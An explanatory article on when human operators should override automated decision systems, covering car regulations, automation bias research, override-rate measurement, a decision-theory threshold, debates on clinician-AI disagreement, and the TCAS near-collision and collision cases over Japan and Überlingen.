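# When and how human operators should override automated medical and vehicle decision systems

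## What an override is, and the two ways people misjudge automation

An override is a human decision to go against an automated system's output, or to stop or replace its action. Examples include a doctor prescribing a drug despite an on-screen warning, a driver braking while the car is driving itself, and a pilot holding altitude when a cockpit computer signals a climb. Hospitals, airlines and car makers rely on such systems because they are right most of the time, and on some tasks more often than the people who use them. But they do fail, so the person supervising them has to judge, sometimes within seconds, whether the system is wrong this time. People can die if the supervisor follows a wrong instruction or rejects a correct one.

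The terms used here come partly from human factors research, which studies how people work with machines, and partly from studies of prescribing software in hospitals. Some terms mean different things in the two fields, so they need some care.

### What counts as an override

Car regulation has the most explicit definition of an override. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers cars that steer and control their own speed while the driver stays responsible throughout. It was issued by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which writes vehicle rules that many countries apply. The regulation defines a driver override as any use of the brakes, transmission, accelerator or steering to intervene temporarily in what the system is doing. "Off mode" is a separate condition, in which the system cannot assist at all. An override rejects one output, while switching the system off also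 discards every later output, including the good ones.

In practice, an override can also switch the system off. UNECE's Regulation No 157 covers automated lane keeping, which does the driving on certain roads until it signals the driver to resume. If the driver holds the wheel and steers firmly enough, this overrides the system and deactivates it. Braking with no hands on the wheel overrides only the speed control, and the car then signals that the driver must take over. The requirements for the off switch are stricter. It must resist accidental presses, and the car must make sure that the driver has control of the steering when the system is switched off.

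Working around a system is different again, because the user leaves it running but keeps its output from getting in the way, as when a driver hangs a weight on the steering wheel to satisfy a sensor that checks for hands. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) describes a subtler version in a Seoul emergency department, where many physicians dropped a medication order after an alert and then entered the same order again. The computer log showed that they had complied with the alert, but the researchers counted any repeat within 48 hours as an override. That seems right, since the patient got the prescription that the alert had warned about.

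Declining a system's proposal is not an override either. Some cars under Regulation No 171 propose a lane change and do nothing unless the driver confirms it. The designers left that decision to the driver and expected either answer. The distinction is thin, because the rule allows a proposal only where there is a justifiable reason for it, so each proposal is to some extent a recommendation. Braking in the middle of a lane change that the car has begun is a clear override.

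### How much authority the system has

How a person overrides a system depends on how much power its designers gave it. The least powerful systems only give advice. The Seoul alerts appeared as a line of text before the physician confirmed the order, and the physician could carry on without responding. The equivalent in a car is a light that comes on when the speed exceeds the limit the system has determined for the road. A person overrides advice by doing something else, so a log doesn't show whether they considered the advice and refused it or never noticed it.

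A soft stop is a warning or limit that the user may pass, sometimes only after giving a reason. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes one for clinicians managing high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. (Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts, predictions or recommendations about a patient.) To close the alert without accepting its suggested order, the clinician must defer it to the next visit or pick a justification from a list, such as a plan to repeat the blood pressure measurement. Similarly, the Regulation No 171 system holds the car to a maximum speed, but the driver can exceed it by pressing the accelerator.

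Hard stops are limits that the user cannot pass alone. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) classes as hard stops both alerts that block an action altogether and alerts that a third party can lift. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* gives the example of an order that can go ahead only after the user consults a pharmacist or a medical specialist. An override is still possible in such a case, but it takes a second person. Lane-keeping cars have hard stops that nobody in the car can lift. Under Regulation No 157, the system will not start if the driver's belt is unfastened, the car detects a relevant fault, or the road is open to pedestrians.

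At the top of the scale, the system acts by itself. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) describes prescribing software at practices affiliated with two Boston teaching hospitals. When a patient's kidneys worked poorly, the software changed the default dose or frequency on the order, and a prescriber who disagreed had to change it back. This is a mild form of automatic action because a clinician still completes the order. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial of a stronger form, software that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. No specialist checks its readings at the point of care, so someone would have to review a reading before anyone could override it.

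When a car steers and brakes itself, the driver can override it with the steering wheel or brake pedal, but the override does not always take full effect. Regulation No 157 lets the car weaken or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision, and lets it delay deactivation during an emergency manoeuvre.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output, or to assume all is well when the system raises no alert, without weighing contrary evidence. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea in the 1990s in work on flight automation for NASA and split it into two errors. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong directive without checking it against other information, or despite contrary information. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

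In *Automation*, Skitka reported an experiment that measured both. Eighty students flew a simple computer simulation, tracking a moving target, watching gauges and pressing buttons as they passed points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive six times. The students knew that the aid could err and that the gauges and map, which showed the evidence of each mistake, were always right.

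Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They still did better overall, with about 89% of their responses correct against 84% for the group that worked alone, so the results don't support ignoring the aid. Its users underestimated it, guessing that its directives were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Evidently, doubting a system in general does not make people check it in a particular case. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

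The obvious remedies did little. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka found no benefit from adding a partner, telling people that they must verify directives, or printing the word "Verify" beside each one. Teaching students about the two errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors. One plausible reason is that people can check a wrong directive, but nothing prompts them to look for an event that the aid misses.

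Those participants were students at a desk, but experience does not seem to prevent the problem. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, found that experts as well as novices monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning* warns that hospital staff under pressure may start to treat the absence of an AI flag as a sign of low risk.

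*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias more loosely, as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. The narrower sense is more useful for judging individual decisions, because a nurse who follows a wrong alert with no way of knowing it is wrong has not shown a bias.

### Under-reliance

The opposite failure is under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring automated output that is better than one's own judgment. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a job without regard for how that affects the people still working in it. Lee and See give an example of disuse from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the potential benefit. Health Education England distinguishes clinicians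 who distrust AI in general, despite strong evidence that it performs well, from those who dismiss a particular recommendation because it contradicts their intuition.

False alarms are a common reason people ignore automation, according to Parasuraman and Riley, and designers often cause them by not accounting for how rare the danger is. Suppose one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous, and an alarm catches 99% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. For every 1,000 prescriptions, it will sound about 50 times for safe ones and about once for a dangerous one. A doctor who learns to click past every alarm will be right about 98% of the time, but the other 2% are the dangerous prescriptions the alarm was installed to catch.

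Under-reliance is hard to prove from results alone. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases, while the model by itself scored 92%. The physicians may have rejected good answers or asked the model poor questions.

### Why the override rate says little

The override rate is the share of a system's outputs that users go against. It is the easiest thing to count, but it does not show whether the users were right. Invented figures for four hospitals, each with 100 alerts, show how misleading it can be.

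| Hospital | Alerts that deserved an override | Alerts that staff overrode | Override rate | Overrides that were right | Bad alerts that staff followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90% | 100% | 0 |
| B | 10 | 90, of which 9 rightly | 90% | 10% | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2% | 100% | 0 |
| D | 20 | 2, both rightly | 2% | 100% | 18 |

Hospitals A and B both have high override rates. At A, careful staff are correcting a very poor system, while staff at B dismiss nearly everything a fairly good system shows them. Hospitals C and D both have low rates, C because its software is good and D because its staff accept whatever the software recommends.

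Real hospitals differ almost as much in the share of overrides that are justified. In Boston, Cho and colleagues found that prescribers overrode 78% of kidney-related drug alerts. Reviewers checked 289 of those overrides against patients' records and judged only 29% appropriate. In Seoul, Park and colleagues found a higher override rate, 93%, but judged 340 of the 355 overrides justified, because hardly any of the alerts suited the patient. They had picked alerts that doctors often overrode, which pushes the rate up. Override rates were also a poor way to identify careless prescribers. In the Boston study, the most frequent overriders overrode 95% of their alerts and the comparison group 79%, yet the share of appropriate overrides was nearly the same, at 28% and 32%.

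The rate also depends on the counting method. An earlier study by the Seoul team used only the computer log and found a rate of 62%. Part of the difference came from orders that doctors dropped and then re-entered.

Override appropriateness is whether an override was right by stated criteria, given what could be known at the time. For a group of overrides, it is the number of appropriate ones divided by the total. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews, of which ten gave override rates and only three gave appropriateness. Appropriateness takes more work to measure because somebody has to read the records. For the Boston study, six clinicians wrote the criteria. Reviewers checked the trend in the patient's kidney function over six months, then the evidence for the prescriber's stated reason, then whether the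 patient had already tried a substitute drug. Two reviewers applying those criteria agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. The Seoul reviewers' kappa was only 0.28 when they judged physicians' responses, so their favourable verdict is less reliable than it looks.

This measure also has a gap, as Hospital D shows. Every override there was right, but staff still followed 18 bad alerts. Reviewers therefore have to sample the outputs that people accepted as well as those they refused, as Park and colleagues did. Even this sampling misses omission errors, because the system produced no output to accept or refuse.

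The outcome of a single case is a poor substitute for the criteria in judging an override. If ignoring a valid drug warning harms one patient in 50, then 49 of every 50 careless overrides will look harmless, and a doctor who judges by results will learn to keep making them. A well-reasoned override can also end badly because of an unforeseeable complication. An override also often hides what would have happened without it, so a driver who brakes does not find out whether the car would have stopped by itself. Outcomes become informative over many cases, as luck evens out, and can then also show that the criteria were wrong.

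## A test for when an override is justified

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, can provide criteria for a good override. In the simplest case, the operator chooses between the system's action and one alternative, knowing that exactly one is right but not which. The choice then depends on how likely the system is to be wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

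### The threshold

Let p be the probability that the system is wrong, given everything the operator knows. Let F be the harm of following the system when it is wrong, and O the harm of overriding it when it is right. Both are measured relative to the right action, so they exclude any suffering the patient would have had anyway.

An operator who follows the system does harm F with probability p, so the expected harm (the average over many such cases) is p × F. An operator who overrides does harm O whenever the system was right, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × O. Overriding is better when p × F is greater than (1 − p) × O, which rearranges to:

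Override when p > O / (F + O)

If following a wrong output and overriding a right one are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and the operator should override only when the system is more likely wrong than right. If following a wrong output is four times as harmful, the threshold drops to 20%, so it can make sense to override a system that is probably correct. For example, a driver might brake for what is probably a shadow because it might be a child. If instead overriding a right output is nine times as harmful, the operator needs to be more than 90% sure that the system is wrong.

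Nobody does this calculation while a cockpit alarm is sounding, so the formula is more useful to the people who write procedures, train staff and review overrides afterwards. A reviewer can check whether the evidence available at the time put p above the threshold, regardless of the outcome.

### Estimating the probability

Estimating p is the hard part. Suppose a system errs in 5% of cases, and a fairly good operator disagrees with it in 80% of its errors and 10% of its correct outputs. Over 2,000 cases, this would give the following results.

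| | System wrong (100 cases) | System right (1,900 cases) | Probability that the system is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator disagrees | 80 | 190 | 80 of 270, or 30% |
| Operator agrees | 20 | 1,710 | 20 of 1,730, or 1% |

The operator's disagreement raises p from 5% to only 30%, because correct outputs are so much more common than errors that objecting to even a small share of them produces more mistaken objections than sound ones. If the harms are equal, 30% is too low to justify an override, and an operator who overrode at every disagreement would turn 100 errors into 210 (the 20 that went unnoticed plus 190 new ones). If F is four times O, 30% is enough. Overriding at every disagreement still produces more errors, but most are of the less harmful kind, and total harm falls by about a third. The two harms balance when F is about 2.4 times O.

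Some critics object to starting the calculation from the system's average error rate. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026) argues that accuracy across a test population does not support any conclusion about an individual patient. It adds that a doctor's errors are mostly scattered, while an AI's errors affect whole subgroups in every hospital that runs the same model. The second point is important, but it is a reason to start from the error rate for similar patients. If that rate is 30%, the same operator's disagreement raises p to 77%, which is enough to justify an override even when the harms are equal. The first point seems too strong, because doctors choose most treatments based on how they worked in other patients and would have little basis for choosing without that evidence.

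### Delay and holding actions

The operator can often check further before deciding whether to override. Suppose that either mistake does 100 units of harm and p is 30%. Following the system then has an expected harm of 30 units, and overriding it has an expected harm of 70. A check that removed all doubt would be worth making if the delay did less than 30 units of harm. In general, the harm from the delay must be less than the smaller of the two expected harms, p × F and (1 − p) × O. Real checks leave some doubt, so they justify less harm from delay. Checking is also worth little when p is already close to 0 or 1, because the result is unlikely to change the decision.

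The operator may also be able to do something temporary, as when a nurse pauses an infusion pump or a driver slows down. This is still an override, since it stops what the system was doing, but it does less harm than a full override if the system was right, so it makes sense at a lower p. Suppose a pause does 10 units of harm if the system was right and 20 if it was wrong. At a p of 30%, the expected harm of pausing is 13 units, which is less than that of either following the system or fully overriding it.

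Whether a pause is safe depends on the case. Some infusions maintain a patient's blood pressure, and stopping one can be dangerous within minutes. Braking sharply on a motorway is hard to undo if another car is close behind.

### Meehl's broken leg

A specific fact can move p much further than a general feeling of disagreement can. Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who compared clinical judgment with statistical formulas, gave the standard example in the 1950s. A formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would drop the prediction, even though the formula has a good record. Broken legs are so rare that the formula's builders had no cases from which to estimate their effect.

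The example shows a limit to the large body of evidence in favour of formulas. Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, sum up that evidence in their Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling: on problems of social prediction, statistical rules are at least as reliable as human experts, and usually more so, when both use the same evidence. Someone who knows about the broken leg has different evidence. Extra evidence also matters in less dramatic cases. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, cite a study in which software made fewer errors than the two best retina specialists when deciding which patients to refer (5.5% against 6.7% and 6.8%). The gap between the software and the clinicians shrank considerably when the clinicians also had the patient's history and notes.

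In the invented example, suppose a broken-leg fact is present in 40% of the system's errors and 1% of its correct outputs. Over 2,000 cases, the fact appears in 40 errors and 19 correct outputs. When the operator finds the fact, p is therefore 40 out of 59, or about 68%, which justifies an override even if the harms are equal. If the fact is the reason the operator disagrees with the system, the operator should not raise p further because of the disagreement.

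Such a fact is strong evidence almost entirely because it appears in only 1% of correct outputs. If operators believe they see one in 5% of correct outputs, p falls back to 30%, no better than plain disagreement. If they believe they see one in 20%, p is under 10%. Meehl warned about this. He thought that clinicians see broken legs far too often, and that they make too many exceptions to a formula once they are free to make them.

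The original broken-leg example sets a demanding standard. Anyone can check a plaster cast, its effect on an evening out is obvious, and the formula did not account for it. A doctor's sense that a patient "looks worse than the numbers" may be useful, but it is hard to check and its link to the outcome is uncertain. A doctor who overrides a dosing recommendation because the patient is old has no broken-leg fact if the software has already adjusted the dose for age.

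### Rules for a whole class of cases

An operator decides one case at a time, but an airline or a hospital has to write rules for everyone, including people who misjudge p. Suppose the operators in the example feel 70% sure they are right whenever they disagree with the system. With equal harms, every override passes the 50% threshold by their own estimate, but they are right in only 80 of 270 disagreements. A rule forbidding these overrides would reduce errors by 110 in 2,000 cases, even though the operator could have sincerely argued for an exception each time.

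A rule about overrides should be judged by their total effect. Managers should permit a class of overrides if the number that correct an error, multiplied by F, is greater than the number that spoil a correct output, multiplied by O. Individual operators are badly placed to make this comparison because it requires data on the results of many people's overrides.

A ban on overrides can be right even if operators judge p perfectly. If the system is 55% likely to be wrong in 30 cases out of 1,000, and each mistake does one unit of harm, each override in those cases prevents a tenth of a unit on average, or three units in total. But if permission to override makes operators hesitate in all 1,000 cases, and each hesitation does a hundredth of a unit of harm, the hesitation does ten units of harm. Other people may also be relying on the operator to comply, which is one reason pilots have a duty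 to follow collision warnings.

None of this supports a ban on all overrides. When a broken-leg fact is easy to verify, the rule can list it as an exception. In the example, an exception limited to that fact would correct 40 errors and create 19. A ban can also cover too broad a class of cases. For example, a ban that suits a system with a 5% overall error rate would harm patients in a group for whom the system errs 30% of the time.

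### When a doctor and an AI disagree

Philosophers have discussed the same problem in medicine, mostly without numbers. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, group the proposals into deferring to the AI, letting the human overrule it, and asking a second doctor. They use a hypothetical case, written with help from clinical experts, to find fault with all three.

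A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a clot in a minor branch of the lung's arteries. Untreated embolisms can be fatal in up to 30% of cases, and the usual treatment is blood thinners. But this patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut, which make blood thinners risky. The evidence is mixed on whether clots this small always need treatment, and guidelines leave the choice to the doctor. An imaginary AI system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as clinicians and has been in routine use for over five years, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced doctor, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely.

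#### Deferring to the AI

Bjerring and Busch make the most explicit argument for deferring to AI. They argue that just as a general practitioner who is unsure about an MRI scan should adopt a more reliable specialist's reading, doctors will have a duty to align their verdicts with an AI that is more accurate, more reliable and better informed than any doctor. The duty holds only if other things are equal. Practical know-how that nobody can encode in software might excuse a doctor from it, and so might a patient's right to refuse AI-assisted care. They also see a conflict, which they do not try to resolve, between this duty and patient-centred medicine. Doctor and patient are supposed to share information and deliberate together, but neither can see how an opaque system reached its verdict.

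Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens, whom Pozzi and colleagues also place in this camp, discuss a closer case, in which a dermatologist and an algorithm reach different diagnoses with similar confidence. They think that deferring seems reasonable, especially for a novice, since the algorithm's developers probably trained and tested it on the opinions of several experts. They fit the camp only loosely, though, because they also argue that doctors cannot yet assess an opaque algorithm well enough to have good grounds for deferring. An algorithm's "80% confident" may not mean the same as a doctor's, and many algorithms are overconfident, so a doctor cannot just use the displayed figure as p. They add that a doctor who rejects the algorithm and turns out to be wrong looks irresponsible, while one who defers has an excuse. If doctors count that blame as part of O, they will override less often than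 is good for their patients.

The lung-clot case does not meet Bjerring and Busch's condition, because PE-TER is only about as good as the doctors. Grote and Berens's argument would favour the full dose. Pozzi and colleagues object that Dr Parker has information PE-TER lacks. She can see that the patient is stable, and the patient has told her about bad experiences with blood thinners. Their other objection, that researchers exaggerate the accuracy of medical AI, does not apply here because they stipulate that PE-TER performs well.

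Whether Dr Parker should raise p in the formula depends largely on whether the history of bleeding is a broken-leg fact. Pozzi and colleagues are not quite consistent about this, since they first describe PE-TER as able to tailor its advice to patients with a high risk of bleeding but later suppose that it may rely mainly on the scan. If PE-TER's advice already accounts for the bleeding, Dr Parker would be counting it twice by raising p, but otherwise she has a strong reason to raise it.

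#### Letting the human overrule it

Many ethical guidelines, and some laws, require that a human be able to overrule a medical AI. Pozzi and colleagues complain that these texts do not specify when overruling is appropriate, so a doctor who dislikes algorithms may reject a reliable one. To illustrate the danger, they cite the Smiler roller coaster at Alton Towers, an English theme park, where five people were seriously injured in 2015 after a human overruled a computerised safety system. They concede that researchers have hardly studied whether wrongly overruling a medical AI has harmed patients.

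This is a fair criticism of the guidelines as advice, but a weaker one of the right to override. Nobody can override a system without the authority to do so, and the threshold supplies the condition for overriding that the guidelines leave out. In the lung-clot case, Dr Parker's authority to overrule the system allows her to choose monitoring, but it doesn't determine whether she should.

#### Asking a second doctor

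Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement". If an autonomous diagnostic AI's diagnosis contradicts that of the doctor in charge, the doctor must get a second opinion from another physician. If the diagnoses match, no further step is necessary. The second opinion must come from a physician because two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other, and can share responsibility for the result, while an AI can do neither. Kempt and Nagel compare the AI to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a contrary diagnosis and then dies before explaining it. They argue that the doctor in charge could not simply adopt the dead colleague's view, because nobody would be left to answer for it.

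The invented example also supports their rule. Suppose a second doctor is as good as the first and judges independently. If the second doctor also disagrees with the system, p, the probability that the system is wrong, rises from 30% to 77%. If the second doctor agrees with the system, p falls to 9%. When the harms are equal, an override is therefore justified in the first case but not in the second. Over 270 disagreements, following this rule reduces the number of errors to 35, compared with 80 if the doctors always follow the system. The consultation is worthwhile if its burden is less than a sixth of the harm of a mistake. The true benefit will be smaller, because real colleagues share training and habits, and the second doctor has often heard the first one's opinion.

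Pozzi and colleagues raise two objections in the lung-clot case. The first is that treatment for an embolism works only if doctors give it promptly, so a consultation could harm the patient. The second is that the consulted doctor might propose a different treatment, such as a clot-dissolving drug. A short call to a colleague would do little harm here, because the patient is stable and Dr Parker plans to wait and watch. The first objection would be decisive if the patient were collapsing. The second objection is stronger because the formula for p assumes two options, and choosing among three may require a third doctor.

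There is also a dispute about what to do when the doctor and the AI agree. In *Agree to disagree*, a reply to Kempt and Nagel, Jongsma and Sand argue that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement. Pozzi and colleagues develop the point, noting that both may be wrong and that a doctor who gets a false confirmation may stop looking. In the invented example, agreement does deserve less scrutiny because it lowers p to about 1%, but only if the doctor and the AI reach their verdicts separately. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel foresee that doctors may let the machine go first and then construct a diagnosis to fit. Agreement reached that way provides very little evidence that the diagnosis is right. To prevent this, they suggest software that only reacts to the doctor's diagnosis, or an appeal to doctors' ethics. The software seems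 more likely to work, since instructions did little to reduce automation bias in Skitka's experiments.

#### Finding out what the disagreement is about

Pozzi and colleagues propose that doctors first work out how they disagree with the system. The doctor and the system may use different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or prioritize different outcomes. The right response depends on the type of disagreement, and could include repeating a test, adjusting a dose or referring the patient to another specialist. Dr Parker might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose. Pozzi and colleagues do not count this as overruling PE-TER, because its recommendation led her to abandon her plan to give no drug. It is still an override by the definition used here, because she rejects the recommended dose.

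They conclude that no standard protocol should govern all such disagreements. They are probably right about treatment decisions like this one, which allow several options and some time to think. The argument is much weaker for alarms that leave two options and a few seconds, where one rule for the whole class can prevent more harm than case-by-case judgment. Their approach also depends on doctors correctly identifying the causes of their own disagreements, and they offer no evidence on how well doctors do that.

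The formula can help with disagreements about evidence and its weight, because those are disagreements about p, but it cannot settle a disagreement about values. The following invented figures show the results of three treatments in 1,000 patients like Dr Parker's. The last three columns add up the harm, counting each clot or bleed as one unit unless the column heading gives it more weight.

| Treatment | Dangerous clots | Major bleeds | Harm, equal weights | Harm if a bleed counts double | Harm if a clot counts fourfold |
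|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose | 10 | 60 | 70 | 130 | **100** |
| Short course | 20 | 30 | **50** | 80 | 110 |
| Monitoring only | 45 | 10 | 55 | **65** | 190 |

Each way of weighing the harms makes a different treatment best (in bold). PE-TER and Dr Parker could use the same numbers in the first two columns and still recommend different treatments. Pozzi and colleagues note that both recommendations could even be cautious, one about clots and the other about bleeding. F and O are inputs to the formula that can't be derived from data about the system's accuracy.

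The patient is the obvious person to supply them. A patient can say whether another bleed frightens them more than a clot, and can refuse a drug altogether. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) cautions that patients cannot reasonably arbitrate between a doctor and an algorithm when they are not equipped to assess either, but this applies only to the first two columns of the table. If the patient refuses blood thinners after a proper explanation, Dr Parker should override PE-TER even if all its predictions are correct.

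## Collision warnings in aircraft: pilots must follow the machine

Pilots can override most of an airliner's automation when they think it is wrong, but international rules almost never let them override its collision warnings. These warnings come from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), usually the version called TCAS II. Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart, and TCAS is a last resort for when a controller or pilot makes a mistake. *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2020), a guide from the airline trade association IATA and the European air traffic management organisation EUROCONTROL, estimates that TCAS II cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five. It adds that pilots' responses affect the system's performance more than any other factor.

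### How TCAS works

About once a second, TCAS sends a radio signal to the transponders of other aircraft, usually out to about 14 nautical miles (26 km). Each transponder replies automatically, normally with the aircraft's altitude. TCAS uses the time the reply takes to arrive to calculate the distance. By tracking distance and altitude over several replies, it predicts when the two aircraft will be closest and how much height will separate them.

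The alerts depend on the time left before a possible collision, not on distance. If two jets fly head-on at 480 knots each, the gap between them shrinks by 16 nautical miles a minute, so with 35 seconds left they are still more than nine nautical miles apart.

A traffic advisory comes 15 to 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest to each other. A voice announces "Traffic, traffic", and the crew look for the other aircraft and prepare to act, but do not manoeuvre yet. If the danger persists, a resolution advisory follows, 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point. This is an instruction to climb or descend, typically at 1,500 feet a minute, or to limit vertical speed. It never calls for a turn, because TCAS cannot measure the other aircraft's direction accurately enough.

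Pilots should start to respond to an advisory within five seconds. TCAS reassesses the situation every second and can strengthen the advisory (to 2,500 feet a minute), weaken it or reverse it. Pilots have only two and a half seconds to start responding to a stronger or reversed advisory. Once the danger has passed, the voice announces "Clear of conflict" and the crew return to their assigned altitude.

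The other aircraft needs only a transponder that reports altitude. If it has TCAS too, the two systems exchange messages over a data link and choose complementary manoeuvres, so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. TCAS does not take controllers' instructions into account, and controllers may not know about an advisory until a pilot reports it.

### Why one crew's override defeats both systems

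Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude, and each has 20 seconds to move after its pilot reacts. If one climbs and the other descends at 1,500 feet a minute, as their advisories direct, each moves 500 feet and they pass 1,000 feet apart. If one crew ignores its advisory and stays level, the aircraft pass 500 feet apart. If that crew moves against its advisory at the same rate, while the other crew follows its own, both aircraft are still at the same altitude when they pass.

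A crew that ignores an advisory also limits what the other aircraft's TCAS can do. According to the pilot training objectives of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, the other aircraft's system becomes less effective than if the unresponsive aircraft had carried no TCAS at all. ICAO reproduced these objectives in a 2002 letter to governments, *ACAS provisions and operational procedures*.

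Law (2002), a EUROCONTROL safety bulletin, describes a case that endangered a third aircraft. A Boeing 737 and an ATR 72 turboprop were flying towards each other at 7,000 feet. The controller told the 737's pilot to descend. TCAS instructed him to climb, but he followed the controller. The ATR's pilot was already descending on his own TCAS advisory. The advisory strengthened, and he descended far enough to conflict with an aircraft 2,000 feet below. If the 737 had climbed, it and the ATR would each have needed to move only 300 feet.

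Another case in the bulletin shows the system working. The pilot of an Airbus A319 had begun descending back to 10,000 feet on a controller's instruction when TCAS issued a command to climb. He climbed, the other crew descended contrary to their own clearance, and the aircraft passed 1,020 feet apart vertically.

### Japan, 2001

On 31 January 2001, two airliners carrying 677 people nearly collided near the Japanese city of Yaizu. According to EUROCONTROL's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), a DC-10 was cruising at 37,000 feet when a controller cleared a Boeing 747 to climb through that altitude. The controller noticed the conflict when the aircraft were about 10 miles apart and told the 747's crew to descend to 35,000 feet. Law's account adds that the controller meant to instruct the DC-10 but mixed up the call signs.

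At the same moment, TCAS called for the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's pilot acknowledged the controller's instruction, and investigators could hear the word "Climb" in the background of the recording. He stopped climbing at 37,200 feet and began to descend. The DC-10's crew followed their advisory, so both aircraft were descending towards each other. The DC-10's advisory strengthened after 15 seconds, and the crew deployed the speed brakes to descend faster. The 747's advisory strengthened after 31 seconds, but its crew kept descending.

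Each crew could see the other aircraft. At the last moment the DC-10's pilots pulled up and the 747's crew pushed down harder, and the 747 passed underneath with an estimated 130 feet to spare. The violent manoeuvre injured 100 people on the 747, nine of them seriously. Investigators calculated that if the 747's crew had followed their first advisory, the aircraft would have been at 37,800 feet at the closest point, about 2,100 feet higher than it actually was.

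The 747's pilot chose to descend because he could see the DC-10's vapour trail, judged that descending would resolve the conflict, and assumed that the controller had considered all the traffic. According to Law, his airline's procedures at the time also put avoiding traffic by sight ahead of following an advisory. Descending might well have worked if the DC-10 had stayed level, but its crew had an advisory to descend, as he could have inferred from his own advisory to climb. Seeing the DC-10 was therefore not a broken-leg fact. It showed him where the other aircraft was, but the advisory was valuable because it was coordinated with what the other crew were about to do.

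The controller's instruction was also weaker evidence than it seemed. In 2002, controllers' radar typically updated every 4 to 10 seconds and showed altitude in steps of 100 feet. The display could lag behind a manoeuvring aircraft by 500 feet. TCAS updated every second and could receive altitude in steps of 25 feet.

### Überlingen, 2002

Seventeen months later, a similar conflict ended in a collision. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working two positions alone and noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

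The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction, but the controller, who did not know about either advisory, repeated his instruction, and they continued to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their own advisory, and the two aircraft collided less than a minute after the controller's first instruction, killing all 71 people on board.

The rules gave the Tupolev's crew poor guidance. ICAO's Rules of the Air made the captain responsible for taking whatever action would best avert a collision, including one based on an advisory, which left the captain to decide whether to follow it. A technical annex warned pilots against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory. The clearest statement, that pilots should follow the advisory when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, was in training objectives attached to a 1997 ICAO letter. Controllers had a firm rule to stop giving instructions once a pilot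 reported an advisory, but it had no effect until they heard the report. German investigators later found that the rules and manuals from ICAO, national authorities, airlines and the manufacturer were incomplete and partly contradictory.

The Japanese investigators recommended stronger wording on both points, but their report is dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision. EUROCONTROL was still preparing Law's bulletin, which collected similar incidents, when the aircraft collided.

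### The rule and its exception

ICAO wrote to governments that August, asking them to make sure airlines trained pilots to follow advisories over controllers. It then amended its rules, which now require pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately "unless doing so would jeopardize the safety of the aircraft", as IATA and EUROCONTROL word it. Pilots must follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. EUROCONTROL adds that they must comply even if they believe they can see the other aircraft.

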